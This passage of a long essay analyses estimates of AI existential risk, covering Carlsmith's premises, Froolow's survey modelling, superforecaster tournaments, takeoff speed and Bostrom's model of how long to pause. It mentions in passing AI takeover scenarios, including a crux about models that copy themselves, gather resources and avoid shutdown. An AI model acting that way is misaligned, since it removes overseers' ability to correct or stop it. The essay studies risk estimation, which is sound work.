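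Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5%. They point out that to get below 5%, someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance of saving humanity must give alignment or oversight more than a 75% chance of doing so if the plateaus fail. They regard this as a strong commitment, but it is weaker than it sounds, because a 50% chance that alignment succeeds and a 50% chance that oversight succeeds if alignment fails already make 75%. A reader who finds those odds and the 80% reasonable gets a risk of exactly 5%, and slightly more optimism brings it below that. The 5% floor therefore depends on the reasons for doubting each layer.

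Their figures aren't directly comparable with Carlsmith's. They cover the next few thousand years rather than the period to 2070. They count a loss of human autonomy as destruction, but not a mere loss of political control, and they also include a terrorist group's misuse of AI.

The layers can work against each other. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a system in 2030 that could destroy a small city. A safety technology stops it, so nobody feels the need for a ban, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. On the alignment fan's numbers, research that raises the chance that oversight works from 40% to 50% cuts the total risk from 21.6% to 18%. The research would cancel that gain if it also made the public complacent and lowered the chance of a ban from 20% to 4%.

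That is a large drop. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that people who put their hopes in a ban should prepare to turn an accident or a near miss into political action, though they don't claim that anyone should let accidents happen. Such people may also prefer liability laws, which make companies pay for harm afterward, to licensing rules that prevent small accidents.

### Merged scenarios and missing dates

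The MTAIR workshop also found that Carlsmith's later premises merge different kinds of takeover. People might hand increasing power to a system that seems well behaved, humans might lose control of a heavily automated economy, or a system might improve too quickly for anyone to respond. Warnings and defenses would help in only some of these cases, but the estimate uses one number for all of them.

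An invented example shows how this can distort the total. Suppose a sudden takeover and a gradual one are equally likely. In the sudden case, the chance of trillion-dollar harm is 90%, and the chance that this harm grows into disempowerment is also 90%. In the gradual case, the two figures are 60% and 10%. Averaging each step across the cases gives 75% and 50%, which multiply to 37.5%. Multiplying within each case first gives 81% and 6%, which average 43.5%. The first method gives too low a total because most of the worlds that reach the last step have a sudden takeover, which makes that step likely. A single estimate for the last step would have to be 58% to give the right total, and few people could work that out in their heads.

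The calculation also leaves out dates. In 2023 a health economist writing as Froolow rebuilt it as a race between outcomes. Each step toward an AI catastrophe has a probability and takes time. Before the catastrophe happens, researchers could find a complete solution to alignment, or an unrelated disaster could occur, such as a nuclear war or a global dictatorship. Froolow simulated this thousands of times, using dates from a survey of people interested in AI risk, and recorded which outcome came first in each run.

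Including a race between catastrophe and a solution to alignment lowered the estimated risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI from 9.8% to 6.7%, or by about a third. A simpler model that uses only the survey's median dates misses this reduction. The median respondent expected a catastrophe, if one came, between 2054 and 2057 and a solution to alignment in 2060, so in that model the solution always arrives a few years too late. But in about a fifth of the responses, the solution came first.

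Part of the 3.1-percentage-point reduction only shifts risk from AI to nuclear war and other disasters. Froolow assumes that researchers solve alignment completely, in one step, and that they mainly lack time, when they could instead lack money or expertise. Respondents may also have already allowed for late solutions when they judged how likely AI was to take over, in which case including the race in the model would count those solutions twice.

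A model with dates is more useful in a dispute about slowing down than one without them. Moving the invention of advanced AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk in Froolow's simulation. Each year of delay added about a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of a good future, but Froolow doubted that the model was sophisticated enough to support that figure.

### Sampling the survey

Froolow (2022) used data from the same survey in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* to argue that people who multiply their best guesses misjudge the danger because they ignore how uncertain each guess is. The survey's 42 respondents came from three online communities interested in AI risk, and 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert. They answered six questions adapted from Carlsmith's premises. The questions were conditional on someone inventing artificial general intelligence and omitted the 2070 deadline.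 A new question separated out catastrophes that people cause deliberately.

The average answers multiply to 18.7%, while the respondents' average direct estimate of the total was 23.2%. The product is lower, as Yudkowsky would predict, but not by much, so the multiple-stage fallacy doesn't seem to have had a large effect on this group. Among the self-described experts, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. Most of the difference between the experts and the full group came from the question of whether an AI with the power to cause a lot of damage would go on to disempower humanity. The experts' average answer was 76%, compared with 57% for the full group.

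Froolow then borrowed a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used to estimate the number of alien civilizations. It works like the MTAIR simulation, except that each of the six random draws is a real respondent's answer, usually from a different person each time. Froolow made 5,000 synthetic forecasts this way.

Just over half of the synthetic forecasts put the risk below 3%, while about one in twenty put it at 50% or more. Froolow's headline average was 1.6%. As in the MTAIR simulation, one low answer makes the product small, and a high answer can't offset it. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product unchanged. Froolow concluded that the risk is more likely than not under 3%, and that funders should put more effort into finding out whether it is.

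A few extreme answers strongly affect the 1.6% estimate. At a reader's suggestion, Froolow left out the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, and the estimate rose to about 7%.

### Two ways to average

The 1.6% also depends on the kind of average. The arithmetic mean of 1% and 50%, for example, is 25.5%. Froolow instead used the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 1% becomes 1/99 and 50% becomes 1. The geometric mean of these two odds is the square root of their product, √(1/99), or about 0.1. Converting that back to a probability gives 0.1 / 1.1, or about 9%.

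The geometric mean of odds gives more weight than the arithmetic mean to extreme confidence at both ends of the scale. An arithmetic mean is almost the same whether a forecaster says 99% or 99.99%, though the odds at 99.99% are about a hundred times higher. The geometric mean has also done well in tests on past forecasts. It suits pooling the final answers of people who have all considered the same question.

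A person deciding what to do needs something else. Suppose the decision-maker thinks there are two possible worlds, equally likely, one with a 1% risk and one with a 50% risk. The probability of catastrophe is then

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 50% = 25.5%.

No other figure is consistent with those beliefs. Suppose a policy would eliminate the risk but sacrifice 15% of the value at stake. If survival without the policy counts as 1 and catastrophe as 0, doing nothing has an expected value of 0.745 and adopting the policy 0.85. Someone who acted on the 9% figure would value doing nothing at 0.91 and reject the policy, losing about a tenth of the value at stake on average.

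Anyone maximizing expected value therefore needs the arithmetic mean of the risks across the worlds they consider possible, weighted by how likely they think each world is. The geometric mean can still be useful earlier, for combining several people's answers into one number for each step. The arithmetic mean of Froolow's 5,000 synthetic forecasts is 9.65%, six times the headline estimate. Froolow preferred the geometric mean but did not insist on it, and considered the spread of the forecasts more important than any average. If each synthetic forecast describes a world humanity might be in, as Froolow suggests, then 9.65% is the number to act on, and the case for a dramatically lower risk mostly disappears.

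### Answers that move together

Even 9.65% may be too low, because the program combines answers from different people as if the answers were independent. In Section 2's example, each of two steps is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. If the two probabilities are independent, their product averages 25%. If they are perfectly correlated, the product is either 1% or 81%, and the average is 41%. Unlike the choice between averages, correlation changes the probability that a rational person should act on.

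With six steps the gap is wider. If one forecaster gives 20% to every step and another gives 95%, their totals are less than 0.01% and about 74%, which average 37%. Mixing their answers at random produces synthetic forecasts that almost always describe a position neither forecaster holds, and these average only 3.6% because most contain several of the 20% answers.

Froolow admits that the method is "incredibly brittle" when answers are correlated, and later tested how much this mattered. The test multiplied each respondent's own six answers, without mixing, and averaged the results:

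| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed across respondents | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own answers | about 17.3% | about 2.3% |

Missing answers may explain some of the difference between the rows, but correlation probably explains most of it. Froolow found only modest correlations between individual questions and judged that the problem might be lowering the result by about half, which is tolerable in an estimate meant to be right only within a factor of ten. The table also shows that an analyst can get either 1.6% or 17.3%, more than ten times as much, from the same 42 people's answers.

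Whether to keep the correlation depends on its cause. Some people may be pessimistic by temperament and give every step a high probability, in which case mixing the answers removes a bias. But the steps are probably linked in reality as well. If alignment is very hard, the resulting systems may also be harder to contain, and a government that handles early accidents badly will probably handle later ones badly. Mixing the answers discards that link, which lowers the risk estimate in a conjunctive model.

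### Doubt about the structure itself

All 5,000 synthetic forecasts also share a structure. Froolow found only one published model with explicit steps and probabilities, Carlsmith's, so the program varies only the probabilities. As a check, Froolow merged some steps, leaving four. Extremely low forecasts became rarer, but the headline estimate barely changed. This addresses the worry that one or two of Carlsmith's premises are redundant, but not Soares's objection, because a shorter list of things that must all go wrong is still a conjunctive model.

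A small doubt about a model's structure can account for most of the risk estimate. Suppose someone accepts 1.6% as the right output for Carlsmith's structure and is 90% confident in that structure. They give the other 10% to the model with four necessary conditions for survival, where the risk is 59%. Their overall risk is then 0.9 × 1.6% + 0.1 × 59%, or 7.3%, and four-fifths of it comes from the model they think is probably wrong. Froolow mentions one specific reason to doubt the structure, which is that the six questions treat AI as a single invention. If many developers build such systems, containing the first one doesn't mean that anyone will contain the next.

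### What the spread is good for

Even if the arithmetic mean is enough for deciding whether to act now, the spread of the forecasts matters for deciding what to find out first. In the example with the two worlds, adopting the policy immediately was worth 0.85. If researchers could discover which world it was before the government had to decide, it would adopt the policy only in the dangerous world, where that is worth 0.85, and do nothing in the safe one, where that is worth 0.99. The average is 0.92, so the discovery would be worth 7% of everything at stake. This is the sound part of Froolow's advice to funders, and it doesn't depend on the 1.6% figure.

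The survey can't show how much such research would find, because respondents can answer 50% for different reasons. One person might think alignment is moderately difficult, so the outcome could go either way. Another might be sure that alignment is either easy or practically impossible, but not know which. These two people should want different policies. For the first, more safety research could well change the outcome. For the second, more alignment research would be either unnecessary or futile, and the most valuable thing to learn before choosing between research and a long pause is whether alignment is possible in time.

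## Why do forecasters given the same questions still disagree?

Froolow's survey collected people's estimates but not their reasons. In three other projects, people with very different views answered the same questions, explained their answers and argued with each other. Their forecasts date from 2022 and 2023, before any of today's leading AI models existed, so the probabilities are out of date. The projects still help show what people disagree about and whether discussion changes anyone's mind.

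All three projects involved superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Those records come mostly from geopolitical questions settled within about two years, so they are much weaker evidence of skill at predicting the rest of the century.

### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises

Good Judgment, a forecasting company funded by Open Philanthropy for this project, had a group of superforecasters review Carlsmith's report. Some of them were experts on AI. Each forecaster first worked alone and gave a probability for each of the six premises. The company then moved the questions to a platform where the forecasters could challenge each other and revise their answers. The table compares Carlsmith's original numbers with the group's medians after the last round, in May 2023.

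| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Effect on the total of using their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | 65% | 80% | × 1.23 |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | × 1.13 |
| Alignment is much harder | 40% | 58% | × 1.45 |
| Over $1 trillion of harm | 65% | 25% | × 0.38 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | × 0.13 |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | × 0.42 |
| All six multiplied | 5.1% | 0.2% | × 0.04 |

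The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith on the first three premises, where their answers multiply to 42% and his to 21%. On the last three, their answers multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They apparently thought that people would be tempted to build dangerous systems, but that these systems would seldom do enormous damage and people would nearly always contain the damage. The disempowerment premise accounts for more of the gap than any other. If the superforecasters had given Carlsmith's 40% for that premise and kept their other answers, their six answers would multiply to 1.7%.

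Carlsmith considers the last premise, that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, largely a question of ethics, and he sees less reason to defer to forecasters on it. *Why They Disagree*, an INSEAD working paper on the public debate about AI, sorts the disputed points into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. By that classification, the gap between 95% and 40% is at least partly moral, and better evidence about AI wouldn't close it.

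When Good Judgment asked forecasters for the probability that all six premises were true, the median answer was 1%, five times the product in the table. Medians don't have to multiply exactly, since the middle answer to each question can come from a different person. But the mismatch is large enough to suggest that the six answers don't fully capture what the forecasters thought. The same group gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2200, but that question covers a much longer period and assumes that someone built AGI by 2070.

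Carlsmith lowered his estimate only slightly because the forecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded him, and without persuasive arguments he wasn't sure how far to trust their numbers on such distant events. He had also already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less than he does. His total was above 10% by then, at least ten times theirs.

### Paying people to persuade each other

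The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. Participants made forecasts, wrote their reasons and revised their answers in teams. The organizers paid bonuses for persuasive explanations. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a broader category of AI catastrophe, which includes events that leave many survivors, the medians were 12% for AI experts and 2.13% for superforecasters.

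According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. Some blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies and forgetting their own reasoning by the time they came. Another thought the organizers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions.

The experts and superforecasters differed in more than expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI risk is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, while a fifth of the superforecasters did, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to the subject. People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so part of the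 disagreement may be about how fragile civilization is rather than about AI.

The wording of a question can greatly change people's estimates of small probabilities. In a separate survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages. One of its employees expected a much smaller effect on the tournament's participants, but the institute hadn't tested this.

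One group put the risk of extinction at 3% and the other at 0.38%, but both gave AI the largest share when they divided an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the risks. They may have thought AI safety was neglected compared with nuclear security. A funder who cares about marginal value would learn more from that agreement than from the gap between the extinction estimates.

### The search for cruxes

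A crux is a point on which changing someone's mind would also change their mind about the main question. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up project in April and May 2023 that tried to find cruxes about AI risk. Of the 22 participants, eleven were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put AI extinction risk below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by Open Philanthropy staff.

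The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each of them had a video call with someone from the other side. On these calls they had to summarize each other's views and suggest cruxes. The skeptics also questioned AI risk experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy.

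| Median probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

The debate caused little of even this small change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited how governments and the public were responding to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were starting to pay attention.

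The project defined existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion. Carlsmith's definition is broader because it includes a future in which many people survive but have permanently lost power to AI. But the project's narrow definition doesn't explain the gap between its forecasters. The concerned group gave a 32% probability to AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, while the skeptics gave 1%.

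The organizers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would be settled by 2030. For each of the most promising, participants estimated how likely the event was and what their risk estimate would be if it happened. The crux expected to reduce disagreement most was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a laboratory. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this crux with a skeptic and a concerned participant, given the pseudonyms Blake and Yael.

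| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that evaluators reach this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Risk estimate if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk estimate if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If evaluators found these abilities, the two would end up further apart, because Yael would react much more strongly. They would move closer only if evaluators found nothing. Rosenberg and colleagues weight the two cases by a compromise probability of about 22%, so the expected gap is

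0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points,

about one point less than now. On their own measure, which uses logarithms, the crux removes about 5% of the disagreement.

Even that depends on the compromise. With Yael's own 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because a person with consistent beliefs can't expect evidence to move them in a known direction. The gap shrinks on average only if Yael is overestimating the chance that evaluators will find such models. The skeptics also couldn't expect to move much, since someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of later putting it at 1% or higher.

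The groups would have reacted differently to the answers to other questions, with each trusting people like themselves. The concerned group's median estimate would fall to 6% if at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own estimates, but the median skeptic's estimate wouldn't change. The most informative question for the skeptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried.

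For one question, participants estimated the chance that enforced international agreements would pause AI capabilities research for at least six months by 2030. The concerned group thought this 5% likely and put the risk at 9% if it happened, compared with about 22% if it didn't. The skeptics thought it 3% likely, and their risk estimate barely depended on it (0.09% if it happened, 0.10% if it didn't).

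Rosenberg and colleagues believe that most participants considered everything an event would reveal about the world, not only its direct effects. Governments able to agree on a pause, for example, would probably handle AI better in other ways too. The concerned group's answers therefore don't show that it expected a pause to cut the risk by more than half. A model of pause policy needs the effect of the pause itself, which these answers don't supply.

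### Short-term predictions and later events

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given what happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%, with median dates of 2035 and 2030 respectively.

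This gives only limited reason to trust the experts on extinction. They also predicted faster progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, and those predictions were less accurate. The experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both failed to beat a simple rule that extended current trends. The institute found no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their beliefs about existential risk.

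The superforecasters' mistakes also concern AI progress, the part of the argument where they differed least from the people who worry more. They were more confident than Carlsmith that capable planning systems would be feasible by 2070. In the follow-up project, both sides gave a probability of about 90% that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields. Fast progress weakens one of the skeptics' arguments, that 2100 is too early for AI to threaten humanity's survival, but it is less relevant to whether people could contain such systems.

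Another forecast from that project supports this. The skeptics gave a 20% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the concerned group gave 10%. AI systems have since solved many open problems in mathematics, but neither group had expected this to change its risk estimate much. The skeptics' median risk estimate was 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. The concerned group would have been slightly less worried if it happened.

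Forecasters have done better over shorter periods, though predicting next year's test scores doesn't require knowing how AI systems will affect the world. In a survey about AI progress in 2025, the median prediction for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the main miss was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median prediction was 20 percentage points too low.

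The Forecasting Research Institute is surveying a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry leaders, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public repeatedly over three years to follow how their views change. In early results, published in *Introducing LEAP* (2025), experts expected major effects on society by 2040 but disagreed widely about how fast they would come. The institute later corrected its account of one question after a critic pointed out that the question had been to predict other people's judgments, so the answers weren't simple probabilities of the scenarios. Good Judgment objected in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the summary of the panel's fifth survey lost the nuance of the full report. Readers who see only a headline median can easily misunderstand what forecasters meant.

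### Takeoff speed

Ten years ago, people who dismissed AI risk often thought that human-level AI was a century away. Many now expect it within a decade and still aren't very worried. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, suspects that the dispute is still mostly about timing, but now the timing of what happens after AI can do all intellectual work. She measures takeoff by progress in physical technology, such as batteries, robots and industrial chemistry. If AI could do all the thinking of the scientists and engineers in these fields by 2028, the measure would be how many years of progress, at the old human pace, the fields then made in each calendar year.

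People who expect a fast takeoff think AI will improve its own software until, within months, it is unimaginably more capable than humans. It could then develop technologies in months, weeks or even days that would have taken humans centuries. In what Cotra calls a slow takeoff, progress accelerates this much only after AI has also automated the physical production of chips and everything else it depends on, but the world still becomes unrecognizable within years. She thinks most skeptics expect no takeoff at all. They think automated science might speed up research modestly, or only keep progress from slowing down.

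Several strategic questions depend on how much automated science would speed up technological progress. If the speedup is large enough, a country with a six-month lead in AI could be centuries ahead in weapons, and a misaligned system could invent a plague and the machines it needs to survive without people. Slowing down would also be worth much more, because even a year or two would let society absorb one enormous technological change before the next. If automated science barely speeds anything up, these arguments are much weaker.

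The follow-up project supports Cotra on one point. Its two groups agreed that AI would probably surpass humans at almost all cognitive work this century, but the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics expected some important tasks to keep needing people, robots to lag behind software, and companies or governments to hold back some systems. They also gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one very bad outcome within a thousand years, ranging from extinction to a severe fall in human well-being. This was close to the concerned group's 40%. Most of the concerned group's probability fell before 2100, while the skeptics spread theirs over the whole period.

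Another result is harder to fit with her explanation. The concerned group gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, and the skeptics gave 2%. Every concerned participant's answer was higher than every skeptic's. If such growth occurred, the median skeptic would put the risk at 0.5% and the median concerned participant would put it at 26%. Those estimates should be close if the groups disagreed only about takeoff speed. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would mean more risk, four expected no difference, and eight thought it would mean less risk because it might show that people could control powerful AI.

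Growth of 15% is far slower than Cotra's fast takeoff, so skeptics might react more strongly to her scenario. But Rosenberg and colleagues found other sources of disagreement, including how often AI systems would develop goals that lead to human extinction. Skeptics saw no strong reason to think such goals were more likely than harmless ones. The speed of technological progress affects how much damage a hostile system could do and how long people have to respond, but not whether the system is hostile.

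### Doubts about long arguments

Comparing Carlsmith's answers with the superforecasters' premise by premise was useful because it showed that they differ mostly on whether society can contain AI failures. But a forecaster may also give a low probability because they distrust the whole argument. In the follow-up project, the skeptics tended to doubt that theoretical arguments with many steps are useful for predicting the future. Someone with that view who fills in Carlsmith's six probabilities can express the doubt only by lowering individual probabilities, and might lower several of the later ones for the same reason. Multiplying them would then count the doubt more than once, which could help explain why the product of the superforecasters' probabilities was below their direct estimate.

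Skeptics thought that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, while concerned participants thought that many things would have to go right for it to survive. Section 3 showed how far apart estimates can be when they start from these two assumptions. Rosenberg and colleagues judged that each group could summarize the other's arguments well, but a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (2024) noticed that the skeptics' summary left out the concerned group's point about survival. The groups may never have properly discussed one of their most important differences.

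Another reader suggested that people who predict something unprecedented need a long argument because they have no past examples to cite, while skeptics can point out that it has never happened. That explains why the concerned group argues this way, but it doesn't make the arguments more reliable. The skeptics' approach also has a weakness, because the absence of past AI catastrophes is weak evidence about systems far more capable than any built so far.

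Breaking the question into parts showed where some of the disagreement lay but did not reduce it. Much of what remained was about which kinds of evidence to trust. Some of the skeptics favored action even at their own low estimates, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Those who wanted stronger evidence were more likely to find it in a demonstration of dangerous behavior than in a seventh premise added to the argument.

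## How long a pause is worth its cost?

Knowing the probability of catastrophe isn't enough to decide whether to pause, because a pause has downsides too. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. The patient must decide whether to have the operation, and whether to wait until surgeons get better at it.

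The launch-or-never test in Section 1 covers only the first decision. It compared 40 remaining years of life with 1,400 and gave a threshold of about 97%. The 1,400 figure comes from assuming that medicine would keep everyone's yearly chance of death at about 0.07%, the rate for a healthy 20-year-old. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If it also made life twice as good, the threshold would be 67%.

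Few people, even at MIRI, want to rule out superintelligence forever, so the practical question is how long to wait.

### When waiting stops paying

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is *P*<sub>0</sub> if the launch happens today, and *t* years of safety research lower it to *P*<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−*rt*</sup>. The risk falls by about 10% a year if *r* = 0.1 and by 63% a year if *r* = 1. People die at a yearly rate *m*<sub>0</sub> before the launch and *m*<sub>1</sub> after a successful one. Bostrom sets these rates at 1/40 and 1/1,400, which correspond to average remaining lives of 40 and 1,400 years.

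Now consider waiting a little longer when the current risk is *P*. Counting everything per year and as a share of the 1,400-year prize, safety research adds *rP* to the chance of success. Against that, each person has a chance *m*<sub>0</sub> of dying first, which costs them the prize only if the launch would have succeeded, so the loss is *m*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *P*). They also get another year of ordinary life, worth 1/1,400 of the prize, which is *m*<sub>1</sub>. Waiting pays as long as

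*rP* + *m*<sub>1</sub> > *m*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *P*),

which means until the risk has fallen to

(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*r* + *m*<sub>0</sub>).

Suppose the initial risk is 50%. At *r* = 0.1, the target is 19.4%, which takes 9.5 years to reach. At *r* = 1, the target is 2.4%, which takes 3 years. At *r* = 0.01, the target is 69%, and the risk is already below that, so the best time to launch is now. At *r* = 0.1, waiting raises expected remaining life from 700 years to about 900, although about a fifth of the people alive today would die before the launch.

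Bostrom's table gives the best delay for a range of starting points. Here are some of its values:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
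| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years in the top right cell as well. A reader who rebuilt the model and posted the results under Bostrom's paper found that it should be 31.4, and the formula agrees.)

The case for an early launch is stronger when safety research is either very fast or very slow. Fast research soon makes the AI safe enough to launch, while very slow research barely reduces the risk as people die waiting. Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is high and research is slow but still useful.

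The model probably overstates the harm of waiting. It assumes a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% of people a year, but the actual 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. A constant rate gets the average lifespan right but moves many deaths from the distant future to the next few years, the period that matters for a short pause. The true rate among people alive today will rise as they age. If it averaged 1%, the 9.5-year wait in the illustration would become about 18 years.

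The best delay also differs from person to person. With the same 50% risk and *r* = 0.1, someone who expects to live another 60 years should want to wait 13 years, while someone with 10 years left should want to launch within a month. Bostrom argues that a society that gives extra weight to its worst-off members should launch earlier than his tables suggest, since the old, the sick and the poor have the least to lose and may not live to see a later launch. He rejects the opposing view that a life is more or less complete at 70 and further years add little, which would favor the young and much longer delays. He thinks people undervalue long lives mainly because of the illness and loneliness that now come with old age.

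### Discounting, better lives and caution

The calculations so far have counted all future years of life equally. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 1,400-year life is worth about 33 years and the 40-year life about 18, so the longer life is worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, down from 35 times as much. The launch-or-never threshold falls from 97% to 44%. Discounting also adds the discount rate to *r* + *m*<sub>0</sub> in the denominator of the timing rule, which lowers the target risk and lengthens the wait.

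Discounting can also favor a shorter pause. If life after superintelligence would be much better, and not only longer, an impatient person wants the improvement soon.

Bostrom's last adjustment is for caution. Most people would refuse a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them, but the bet is fair in a model that only adds up years. He therefore makes the value of a life proportional to its length (discounted and adjusted for quality) raised to the power 0.74, a typical figure from health economics. Doubling that length then multiplies the life's value by 1.67, so a person would take the bet only if the chance of winning was above about 60%. Many people would want better odds, and they should wait longer than Bostrom's figures imply.

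The table shows how the best delay changes for an initial risk of 50% as each adjustment joins the earlier ones.

| Version of the model | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| With a 3% discount rate | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| Later life also twice as good | launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
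| Extra years also worth less and less | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years | 1.6 years |
| Risk at launch in the last version | 47.9% | 20.6% | 4.2% | 1.3% |

The adjustments hardly matter when safety research is fast, but when it is slow, they change the optimal choice from launching now to waiting 29 years and back again. Even in the cautious version, the optimal choice is to launch at nearly even odds of killing everyone.

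### Pausing with the finished system in hand

Safety research probably won't proceed at a constant rate. Before AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can probe it, observe it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their work. Bostrom expects a burst of progress then, followed by diminishing returns. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that.

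At these rates, a 50% risk falls to 35% in under four months and to 26% after 1.3 years. If AGI existed today and the later rate were 5%, the best pause would also last 1.3 years, because further research would reduce risk too slowly to justify the deaths during a longer pause. The best pause is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5% and 6.3 years if it is 80%.

The same assumptions can support reaching AGI faster and then pausing before launch, which Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In one scenario, AGI is ten years away, launching it today would carry a 50% risk, and research before AGI lowers that risk by 5% a year. If nobody can change the arrival date, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once AGI arrives and then launch, with a risk of about 16%. If the decision-maker could have AGI immediately, the best plan in the model is to take it, pause for 1.3 years, and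 launch with a 26% risk, because ten more years of deaths and delayed benefits would be a greater loss than the extra ten percentage points of risk.

The value of this advice depends on how likely it is that someone can hold back the finished system. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is only a few months ahead. If competition ruled out any pause in this scenario, hurrying would mean launching at a 50% risk, compared with 30% on the original schedule. A company that can speed up on its own, but can pause only if its rivals do, may be able to follow only the first half of the advice.

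The best length for a pause also depends on the ordinary death rate. If early AI systems helped to spread biological weapons and doubled the death rate, the best pauses would generally be shorter. If medicine cut the death rate to 1/1,400 before the launch, far fewer people would die during a pause. For AGI available today with a 50% risk, the best pause would then grow from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if the discount rate were 1.5%. Bostrom agreed with a commenter that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer, though he finds that progress slow so far.

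Finally, he lets decision-makers learn how dangerous the system is. They start by treating seven levels of risk, from 1% to 99%, as equally likely, for an average of 50%. They test the system each time research has cut its risk by another fifth, and a system with a 40% risk fails a test 40% of the time. By the first test, about two months in, the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers that average to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%.

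With tests, the best policy is to launch when the results are good enough, so the launch date depends on the results. In the scenario where AGI exists today and later progress is 5% a year, the average delay is 1.4 years if the system's initial risk was really 1%, and 8.9 years if it was 99%. Compared with the best fixed pause in this scenario, testing lengthens the average delay from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If later progress is 10% a year, testing shortens the delay from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk. In both cases, testing improves expected outcomes.

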